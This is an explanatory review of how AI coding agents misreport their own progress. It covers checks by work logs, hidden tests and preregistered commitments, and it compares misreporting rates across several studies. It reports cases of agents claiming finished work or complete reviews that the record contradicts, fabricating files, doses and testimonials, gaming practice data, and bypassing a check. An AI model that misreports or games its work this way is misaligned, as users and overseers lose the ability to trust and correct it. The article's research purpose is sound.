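# Checking AI agents' claims about their own progress through advance commitments and automatic scoring

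## What is a progress claim, and how can it be checked?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Current agents can work unsupervised for many hours. When an agent finishes, it writes a report. A *progress claim* is any statement by the agent about what it has done, what it has achieved, or how its work will perform. Developers often accept work based on these claims, and a second agent that picks up the task later may have little other information. Relying on the claims is risky. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports it sampled.

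Some checks rely on advance commitment. The agent, or whoever runs it, writes down a prediction, test or plan before the result exists, and a program later compares it with what happened. Most of the research on these checks dates from 2026, and much of it consists of preprints or developers' accounts of their own systems.

Progress claims differ from forecasts of world events and from companies' and laboratories' general claims about their AI systems. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), agents give probabilities for questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and receive a score once the markets resolve. Those agents can't affect the outcome, but an agent that predicts the speed of its own code also writes the code and may well choose the test, so it can change the result as well as the prediction. As for general claims, the research institute Ai2 complains in a post, *Evaluating agents for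 scientific discovery* (2026), that teams announce agents able to produce entire research papers, usually without evidence to match. Checking a claim like that takes a benchmark with many tasks, whereas a progress claim concerns a single piece of work that somebody can open and test.

### Three claims in one report

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database engine, the program that stores its records and answers queries about them. The agent gets the source code, correctness tests and some sample queries to time. After six hours it reports, "30% faster, all tests pass." This example is invented, but the job is realistic. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. One task was to improve the efficiency of a graph database built on SQLite, a widely used engine.

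Those five words can carry three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An agent's claim about what it did, such as that it ran the tests, can be checked against the *work record*, the log of the agent's tool calls, their outputs and the files it changed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) explain in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the agent writes its plan and its report, whereas the surrounding software writes the log as each call happens. A program can therefore look up whether the test command ran and what it printed. It can also check a claim that the agent did not touch the configuration file, which stands if the log shows no call that touched it. A language model extracted 20,641 claims from the reports in their study, and about 62% of these concerned actions, 32% outcomes and 5% things the agent had left alone.

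Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check largely mechanical in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, and counted a file as touched when at least one line unique to it had appeared in the output of the agent's tools. They say an agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its transcript contradicts. The check therefore doesn't require judging the agent's intentions or the quality of its review, though a language model still has to read the report and decide what the agent claimed.

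The work record cannot always settle a claim, even one about past actions. Suppose the database tests passed in hour four and the agent edited the engine again in hour five. The claim "all tests pass" may still be true, but it is unsupported because nobody has run the tests on the version the agent delivered. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Yang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in ordinary development work, where an agent announced a fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health result from an older version. They left 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work at the relevant moment.

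The times printed in the log depend on how the agent did the timing. It may have timed the old engine from a cold start and the new one with the data already in memory. To check the claim, someone has to run the same sample queries on both versions several times, using the same machine. If the 30% improvement appears again, the claim holds for those queries.

The remaining claim, about what will hold, is that the engine will be 30% faster in the company's daily use. Logs and repeat measurements can't settle this, because the queries in question have not arrived yet. Only an *outcome* can settle it, meaning the result, in the world or on a test, that decides whether a claim or prediction was right. A month of real traffic would give the best answer, but it would come late. The usual substitute is a *hidden test*, which the agent can neither see nor query while it works.

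An agent's work can score much higher on cases the agent has tried than on cases it has not. In OWE-Bench, a separate program scores each frozen submission by the same formula on the cases the agent had and on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two, submissions scored about 18 points higher on the cases the agents had, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what current technology allows. One software attempt in seven passed every development check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. On the graph database task, Gemini 4 Argon added shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data. Timing such an engine again on the practice data would confirm the gain, however many times the test was repeated. A hidden test is still only a substitute for real use, and its author has to guess what real queries will look like.

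Keeping the claims separate also prevents accurate reports from being judged false. *AgentSWE* does not count a failure on held-out cases, by itself, against a report about development testing. A report of "30% faster on the sample queries, not tried on others" is accurate even if the company's users notice no difference. An agent that says it ran tests it never ran has made a false claim, even if the code would have passed. Yang and colleagues recommend wording like the first report's, which limits the claim to what was tested. In one of their cases, an agent started a plugin in isolation in 19 milliseconds, using a stand-in for part of the real application, and assured the user that it would start normally. The user's next attempt hung. They suggest that a faithful report would have given the 19 milliseconds, mentioned the stand-in, and listed startup in the real application as still to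 be checked.

### Before, during or after the work

A *checker* is the program, model or person that compares a claim or prediction with the work record or the outcome. Somebody has to decide what the checker will look for, and the timing of that decision matters a good deal.

A developer can wait until after reading a report to decide how to check it. Yang and colleagues suggest questions for this kind of check. When an agent says a job is complete, the reviewer should ask which outcome it has established and under what operating conditions. When it cites a test result, the reviewer should ask whether the result belongs to this version of the program. This approach needs no preparation and works on any report that comes with a log. Its weakness is that the agent has already chosen what to measure. An agent that timed the engine on ten sets of queries can report only the best result, and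 a reader who has only the report will not know about the other nine. The developer may also set the standard after seeing the result, for example by deciding that a gain of 19% was roughly what the company wanted.

Other systems check while the agent is working. *Schema* (2026) describes one for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The agent writes a program that predicts how the game will respond, and commits to a sequence of moves. Before each move, the surrounding software obtains the program's prediction, then makes the move and compares the result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, the software discards the remaining moves and returns the unexpected result to the agent. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, but its agent could bypass the comparison by accessing the game directly, and the developers could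 only instruct it not to.

The database agent could work in the same way. Before adding an index (a lookup structure that lets the engine find rows without scanning a whole table), it would predict that the time for one slow query will drop from 40 milliseconds to 10. If the query then takes 38, the agent has misunderstood something and has five hours left to find out what. Such predictions help the agent with its work, but they help the company less, because it still has to trust the agent's claim about how the finished engine will perform.

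The remaining option is to write the check before the work starts and apply it at the end. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes such a system for machine-learning experiments. Planning agents write a contract that names the run, the files that must exist when it finishes, and the measurements with their permitted ranges. Before any code runs, reviewing agents reject any contract that has placeholders or missing fields. After the run, a program queries the experiment log and withholds the claim of success if any item is missing. Chen tested the system on only eight tasks, of which seven passed and one failed at the contract stage.

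Chen's example contract also shows how weak an advance check can be. It requires only at least one completed pass over the training data and a validation loss (a measure of error) between 0 and 5, so a run could meet its terms and still produce a poor model. Writing the check early stops people from changing it later to suit the results, but it still has to be a check that bad work would fail.

### One commitment from start to finish

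A *commitment* is a prediction, test or plan that someone fixes before the outcome is known, in a form that nobody can later change without being noticed.

The agent reads the source code and, before editing anything, states a 0.8 probability that the engine it delivers will be at least 30% faster on a hidden set of queries.

This claim is not yet precise enough to score. If a workload takes 100 seconds now, "30% faster" could mean that it will take 70 seconds, or that the engine will process 30% more queries per second, in which case the workload will take about 77 seconds. The figure also depends on how improvements are averaged. If one query takes 90 seconds and another takes 10, and the agent cuts only the shorter one, to 4 seconds, the average improvement per query is 30%, but the total time falls by 6%. An agent that could choose the definition after doing the work could defend either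 number.

So the prediction needs a *resolution rule*, fixed in advance, that turns an outcome into a verdict. For example, a program could run the old and new engines alternately on the same machine, ten times each, over 500 hidden queries, and compare their median total times. The verdict would be "yes" if the new median is at least 30% lower, but a single wrong query result or a failure to deliver within six hours would make it "no". Without the conditions on errors and lateness, a broken engine might be left out of the scoring instead of counting as a "no".

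Next, somebody makes sure the agent can't change the prediction or the rule without being noticed. They can give the text to a third party or publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does.

The agent then works for six hours. It may change its plan at any time, since it has committed only to the prediction. When it delivers the new engine, the company freezes that version and the program runs the comparison. Suppose the old engine's median time is 100 seconds and the new engine's is 81, with every result correct. The new engine is 19% faster by the agreed measure, and the verdict is "no".

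The last step is to score the forecast. One common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a perfect score is 0. The agent said 0.8 and the outcome was "no", so it scores 0.64. Had it said 0.3, it would have scored 0.09. One score is weak evidence, since sound forecasts of 80% should fail one time in five. It takes a run of scores to show whether the agent is overconfident. The agent's work still has value, because the company has a faster engine, and "30% faster" may be accurate for the sample queries. The company now also has a figure for the hidden queries that does not depend on the agent's choice of test.

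The parts of this procedure are all older than AI agents. In preregistration, which is used in clinical trials and psychology, researchers record their hypotheses, measures and analysis before they run a study, so that readers can tell predictions from explanations that came afterwards. Cryptographic commitment, formalised in the 1980s, lets a person lock in a message without revealing it and later prove that it hasn't changed. Proper scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score for stating the probability they actually hold. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known example in 1950.

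Preregistration has taken more than one form in AI research. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for people who run experiments on agents, with fields for the exact model and the complete prompts. ReplicatorBench, a benchmark described by the Center for Open Science, requires the agent itself to register a plan for replicating a study before carrying it out.

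Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, put most of these pieces together, and one of their trials happens to concern a database. An agent had to choose up to four indexes for SQLite to serve 16 families of queries, four of them with heavy traffic. Its score was the reduction in the engine's work, weighted by traffic, on condition that every query still returned the same result. The commitment in this case was a test and involved no probability. The protocol requires the people running it to register the task, model, budget, baseline, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run, and to freeze the agent's output before anyone reveals the final scores. The output then passes the first stage if

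LCB[μ(A\*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ

where μ(A\*) is the average score of the agent's output, μ(b) that of the baseline, LCB the lower end of a confidence interval, and δ the smallest gain that the registration counts as useful. In words, even a pessimistic reading of the measurements has to show a worthwhile improvement. (The SQLite trial scored every case in a finite workload, so it could use the exact average.) Later stages ask a further question, whether the agent's experiments were needed to reach the result at all.

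A deterministic program recomputes the decisions from the frozen records, so an outsider can repeat the arithmetic. The order of events is harder to confirm, because Ning and colleagues collected and replayed the records themselves and state that no independent authority had countersigned the registrations. Their protocol requires that countersignature before a formal certificate can be issued.

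## How often do agents misreport their own work?

Registering a task, freezing the output and hiding a test are worth the effort only if agents' ordinary reports are wrong often enough to matter. Researchers measured how often this happens in several ways during 2026, and their headline rates range from about 15% to about 80%. The agents and tasks differ between studies, but a good part of the range comes from using different denominators. One study divides by failed runs, another by reports, and another by problems that developers complained about.

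### Reviews with unopened files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five jobs in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. Three of the folders hold code, such as the 221 files of a payments service that the agent must either clear for release or hold back. The other two hold text, with 240 mathematical proofs to vet in one and 519 documents from a software team's backlog to turn into a work plan in the other. Every job is feasible, since even the largest folder, the proofs, would fill only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide a gap, and included a request to say how they had scoped the review.

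Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the tool calls to identify which files each agent had opened. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's final report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the report claimed a complete review, disclosed that some files were unopened, or didn't mention them.

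In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those 774 reports, 409 claimed a complete review, 213 did not mention the gap, and 152 disclosed it. One Claude Sonnet 5 run opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. A Claude Opus 5 run on the same folder opened 87 and told the user that 113 unread proofs were the main gap in its account.

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims full coverage or doesn't mention the gap. By that standard, 80.4% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports, and 52.8% had reports containing an outright false claim. Across all runs, including the 366 in which the agent opened everything, the figures were 54.6% and 35.9%.

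The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents (helpers that do part of the main agent's job) in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5%. The share of all runs is probably more useful to a developer deciding whether to allow subagents, because it measures how often they would receive a misleading report.

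Model rankings are just as sensitive to the definition. Grok-4.6 made an outright false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. In every incomplete run, Claude Opus 5 either disclosed the gap (25 runs) or claimed a complete review (36 runs), which gave it the lowest misleading rate, 59.0%, despite a high rate of outright false claims. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest misleading rate, 96.2%.

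Agents that skipped files missed more of the planted defects. Each folder contained between one and four, such as a fraud alarm that somebody had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have reported, against 32.4% for agents that opened every file. These figures pool all five jobs, so some of the difference may reflect which jobs the agents tended to finish. Agents that disclosed a gap let their users know that the review was partial, but they missed 76.8%, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

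The reports were sorted by a language model, which Smyth and colleagues had judge each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, so the model is consistent, although it could make the same mistake eight times. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report claimed full coverage or just didn't mention that the run was incomplete, which affects the 52.8% figure more than the 80.4% figure.

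### Is the definition too strict?

Like agents, human reviewers rarely read everything. An engineer asked for a security audit might search for the code that handles card numbers and skip the page templates, and nobody would call that dishonest. If OverclaimBench penalised agents for working this way, its rates would be a poor measure of misreporting.

The benchmark is lenient about selective reading. A file counts as opened if the agent sees one line unique to it, so a single search that returns such a line from each of 100 files counts as opening all of them. An agent can also skip files without being marked as dishonest, provided it says so. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In another run that opened every file, GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines, and the benchmark accepted this as complete.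 A stricter rule about reading would have counted more overclaims.

The objection is stronger for the 213 reports that did not mention the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra told its user that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service and had inspected certain shared code and payment paths. Every number in that statement was correct, but the agent had not opened 85 of the files. Smyth and colleagues count the report as misleading because a reader would assume that the agent had read them. Anyone who thinks the reader should have asked can exclude all 213 reports, which leaves the 409 explicit claims, or 35.9% of all runs.

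The rule also treats missing one file the same as missing a hundred. When Smyth and colleagues forbade subagents, agents still opened 86.9% of the files on average, so many of the gaps must have been small. But runs that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed completeness about as often as runs that had read nearly all of it.

A bigger reservation is the choice of jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because real codebases are like that and partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, and an agent asked to fix one function would probably do better. The jobs were also refined mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

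### Reports from real development work

Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports on whatever work developers happened to be doing, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who had agreed to share their logs from public repositories. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that did not concern work or whose status they could not settle, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels.

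At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A claim was not counted as false or unsupported solely because it lacked a test.

This measure is broader than OverclaimBench's because it includes wrong counts and mistaken diagnoses as well as false claims of completion. A report in this group may still be mostly right. Yang and colleagues caution that 37.24% is the rate in their sample, not an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. Each session contributed one report, regardless of its length. Claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute did not count against a report, which lowers the figure. Sessions whose work the developer abandoned may be missing from the collection.

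To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a different set of claims, which agents had admitted were false after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories. Some claims fit more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100.

- Overstated task success (69.3%): the agent announced a finished job or a working feature that the records did not establish.
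- Misreported observations (13.3%): one agent said the list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when it had added four.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%): another blamed a particular audio component for a silent player without having isolated it as the cause.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%): a third said its fix was already in a set of changes that had been merged over an hour before the fix existed.

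Cases in the largest category often involved substantial real work. In one, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a shared codebase. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The agent found the mistake and pushed the work to the right branch only after the developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.

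A user had to notice each of these problems for it to be counted, so the categories probably overrepresent problems that are easy to notice. Users complain sooner about a feature that fails on first use than about a miscounted list.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57). A tenth of the cases took more than half an hour. The recorded time excludes the time users spent reading the agent's output and typing replies, so it understates how long they spent on the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. Yang and colleagues did not match the two sets for how well the software was working, and broken software can annoy people even when the agent reports on it accurately. These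 figures also cover only the claims that somebody caught.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied far more sessions, 20,574 from 1,639 repositories, and looked for a broader range of problems. They counted as misalignment any breakdown between a developer and an agent that becomes visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. GPT-5.4 extracted and labelled 16,118 such episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

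Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, making it the third most common problem, after violating a developer's explicit constraint and misreading the developer's intent. This is a share of episodes, not sessions, and a session can contain several episodes or none. An episode can also carry more than one label. The method can't detect false reports that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without comment.

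Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. False reports may not have become more frequent, because misalignment of all kinds, measured per user message, fell over the same period. If agents write less faulty code, their other faults make up a larger share of the remaining episodes. A shift towards command-line sessions later in the period could also have raised the share, since inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in sessions inside a code editor. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share still drifted upwards in each, but neither trend was statistically significant.

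Model developers can see much more of this traffic than outside researchers can, and some now track false completion in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic in its GPT-5.6 card. Smyth and colleagues cite these entries without any rates. The entries are good evidence that the developers recognise the problem, but they can't be compared with the figures above without rates and denominators.

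### Claims of success after a failed task

Some benchmarks use a program to check whether a task succeeded, so researchers can pick out the failed runs and examine what the agent said about them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this with 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, where agents from eight model families handle customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program compares the system's state at the end of each run with the state that the correct actions would have produced. A false success is a failed run in which the agent claims to have succeeded, for example by telling the customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it.

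The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. These failures were classified by text patterns in the closing message, such as "successfully" or "I cannot". By this method, 616 were false successes (35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs), 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. People who checked 200 of the labelled runs by hand agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The share of failures classified as false successes ranged from 13% to 79% across models.

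The type of task made an even larger difference. False successes were 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but 3% in the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer has some control of its own and can check whether the agent's fix worked. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims. However, the evidence comes from a single domain that differs from the others in many ways, and Advani says that researchers need more environments of this kind to establish the cause.

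Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, shopping and payment apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops, so no one has to interpret its prose. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success". The models are from the period of GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded "success" on finishing, since their status carried no information. Including them would have raised the rate.

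These counts leave out false claims in successful runs, such as a wrong account of why a fix worked.

*AgentSWE* includes a smaller audit that compares whole final reports with the record. The reports come from coding agents that had built a new agent from a written requirement or tried to improve an existing one. AI tools proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. The record contradicted 6 of the 42 reports on new agents and 3 of the 19 on improvements. In four of the six on new agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved, one round after it had received feedback that no citations matched.

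All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. This suggests checking claims of completion first, since an agent that says it fell short is probably telling the truth. The sample is small, however. If 13% of such admissions were false, a sample of 21 would still contain no false ones about one time in twenty. These reports also claimed less, so there was less for the record to contradict.

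In 13 of 33 *AgentSWE* runs where a coding agent had modified an existing AI agent product, the modified product later reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. This result is separate from the previous one because the product made these claims, not the coding agent that modified it.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Source | What counts as misreporting | Rate | Out of | Who or what decided |
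|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming a complete review with a file unopened | 52.8% | 774 incomplete reviews | Tool log, then Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% | 435 sampled reports | Two researchers |
| Tang and colleagues | A misstated status that drew an objection | 22.6% | 16,118 misalignment episodes | GPT-5.4, with human checks on samples |
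| Advani, tau2-bench | Claiming an action that did not happen | 35.6% | 1,730 failed runs | Final state, then text patterns |
| Advani, AppWorld | Recording "success" after failing | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs with a status | Program |
| *AgentSWE* | A final report that the record contradicts | 14.8% | 61 final reports | AI labels, reviewed by researchers |

An average of these rates would not describe any actual group of reports. Converting them all to a share of all runs would make some rows easier to compare, but Tang and colleagues counted complaints and Yang and colleagues counted reports, and neither count can be converted. The studies also define misreporting differently. Yang and colleagues count the pull request that went to the wrong place as a false claim of success, but OverclaimBench would not count it, because no files went unread.

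The studies are not fully independent either. SWE-chat supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, and Yang and colleagues found their conceded claims by starting from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled inaccurate self-reporting. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

A developer who receives a report of completed work wants to know how often such claims are false. The table doesn't give this rate directly, but *AgentSWE* provides enough detail to calculate it. Its agents claimed completion in 40 reports, and the record contradicted 9 of them (22.5%).

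In OverclaimBench, at least about 53% of claims of a complete review were false. Agents made 409 false claims of a complete review and opened every file in 366 runs. Even if all 366 of those reports claimed a complete review, 409 of 775 claims would be false. The same calculation for tau2-bench, with 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, gives a minimum of about 7%.

The gap between 53% and 7% is much wider than the gap between the rates in the table, mainly because the agents succeeded far more often on tau2-bench. Suppose an agent reports success after every real success and after half of its failures. If it succeeds at 90 tasks out of 100, it will claim success 95 times, and 5 of those claims will be false. If it succeeds at only 30, it will claim success 65 times, and 35 of those claims will be false. The agent misreports the same share of its failures in both cases, but on the harder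 tasks more than half of its claims of success are false.

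## Are false reports mistakes, confabulation or gaming?

These rates don't show why the reports were false. The cause affects which check to use, because an agent that misreads test output needs different supervision from one that lies about it.

Suppose the database agent reports "all tests pass" when two tests failed. It may have made an *error*, such as overlooking the two failures in 3,000 lines of test output. If agents make plain errors, they should also sometimes report failures that never happened, and such errors should become rarer as models get better at reading logs.

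Or the agent may have *confabulated*, meaning it gave a plausible account that the record doesn't support, with no evident intent to deceive. Perhaps it never ran the last group of tests, and wrote the sentence because reports on finished work usually contain one like it. If so, false details should appear mostly where the record is empty or the agent's memory of it has been shortened.

The false report could also be *gaming*, or appearing to succeed without doing what was asked. If graders in training preferred reports that sounded successful, the model will have learned to write them. Its false statements should then mostly make its work look better than it is, and they should be most common where the work is hard to check. They should also change if the model comes to believe graders want something else.

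The remaining possibility is *deception*, in which the agent noticed the two failures and wrote the opposite so that the user would believe it. Its reasoning might mention the plan, or the agent might try to hide the evidence.

These explanations overlap. Gaming explains how a model developed a habit of false reporting in training, whereas error, confabulation and deception describe what happened in a particular run. A model rewarded for reports that sound successful could produce them by confabulating or by lying.

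### The case for apparent success

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that agents pursue apparent success at their tasks. His evidence comes mainly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on difficult jobs that agents worked on unsupervised for long periods.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

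Greenblatt suspects that such agents act on a jumble of heuristics that did well in training, aided by motivated reasoning and confabulation. He doesn't think they have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work. He mostly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If skipping a tricky part and keeping quiet scored better than attempting it and visibly failing, training would teach the model to skip it. This would fit his observation that agents mostly skipped the harder parts and almost never said they were unsure about the quality of their work.

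Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have this effect. Graders may have been unable to tell a convincing summary from finished work, so the model would have scored worse when it admitted a gap than when it hid one. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy to finish that the model always did what it reported. It would then never have learned the difference between finishing a job and saying it had finished. Smyth and colleagues did not test either idea.

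The strongest reply to Greenblatt is that much of what he describes could come from a lack of ability. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post asked how anyone can distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. Greenblatt concedes that in many of his examples he can't say how much is misalignment rather than limited capability. An agent that relaxes a difficult constraint may not have understood it. He also offers fairly innocent explanations for some cases. For example, the agent converting the program may have left the old functions in place because training had punished it for changing tests that relied on them.

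His evidence is also limited to his own experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he gave no counts. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents. OverclaimBench found misleading reports from newer models, so the problem was not limited to his setup, but counting such reports can't show whether he is right about their cause.

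### Was the truth in front of the agent?

An agent can't knowingly conceal evidence it never saw. One useful test is therefore to check whether the agent's context, the text it had available when it wrote the report, contained evidence that its claim was false.

In OverclaimBench, the agent's own tool calls were in its context. But it could easily have failed to notice that it had skipped a proof, because it would have had to compare a list of 240 files with a long series of commands.

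*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used obstacles that were harder for agents to overlook. It gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. GPT-5, also one of the models tested, judged whether each final response disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Average rate |
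|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools disabled | Not reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| Readable file that lacked the answer | Not reporting that information was missing | 76.4% |
| Unreadable file with a similar one beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| No tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% |
| File to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |

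When the file did not exist, agents fabricated one on the user's computer in 45% of cases, and nothing in the file or the response showed that it was invented. This is hard to explain as a misreading.

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide failures from their bosses. Their formal condition for it is

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R the agent's final report, τ the full record of the run, and Φ a function that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. In words, the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The condition does not mention what the agent knew, so an honest mistake could satisfy it too.

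The direct evidence that agents knew their reports were false comes from ten logs that Guo and colleagues selected as illustrations. In one, the agent looked for a drug dose, the log recorded "Dose found: None", and the agent gave a specific figure anyway. Because the logs were selected, they show that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

A further experiment is more informative. Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report anything abnormal. The share of responses that hid the problem fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. An agent can't report an error message it hasn't noticed, so in many of the original runs the agent had probably noticed the problem and left it out. (The instruction may also have made agents look more carefully.)

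An agent may leave a problem out of its report without meaning to hide it. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the rate fell by between 22.5 and 40 percentage points. They also suggest that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch and carry on as if the tool had worked.

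Cases from the AI Village, a long-running project by AI Digest, are messier. Its agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and they pursue open-ended goals such as reducing poverty. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

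One set of emails promoted a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned the tool down in separate replies to two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the rejection it received as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's memory file, which it received with every prompt, contained both Sonnet's claim and the rejection.

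Opus had the correct information but may not have noticed the contradiction, which Tekofsky considers the most obvious explanation. If so, one agent made an error and the others added invented details to it.

False statements in the agents' emails about a puzzle game are harder to excuse, because no mistaken claim prompted them. Most of the agents wrote accurately at first and began making false statements after five to ten emails. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers and player numbers. Its reasoning before it produced the numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which explains their purpose but doesn't show whether the model treated them as false.

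With OpenAI's o3, an invention could turn into an honest error. When o3 lacked information, it often made up a placeholder, such as an account name and password. The Village software compresses agents' memories over time, and Tekofsky suspects that this drops the note marking the placeholder as invented. She says o3 did this far more than the other agents, but gives no counts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly blamed software bugs for its own trouble with pressing buttons, and gave up. Because this false statement wasn't a boast, it supports error or confabulation as part of the explanation, although blaming the software also excuses the agent. Across 16 models, each run for dozens to hundreds of hours, Tekofsky's team had not noticed an agent say it intended to lie and then lie.

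### Does a fresh question bring an admission?

Another test is to ask the agent again. When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. One agent set up some computers with a script that printed errors, and reported only that the job was done. When he found that the machines didn't work, the agent turned out to know that the script had failed. Another agent compared several solutions without flagging that one was blatantly cheating, but said so as soon as he asked.

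These admissions count against a simple lack of ability, since the agent could identify the problem. They also count against determined deception, since an agent set on deceiving would probably keep lying. They fit a habit of leaving out bad news unless asked.

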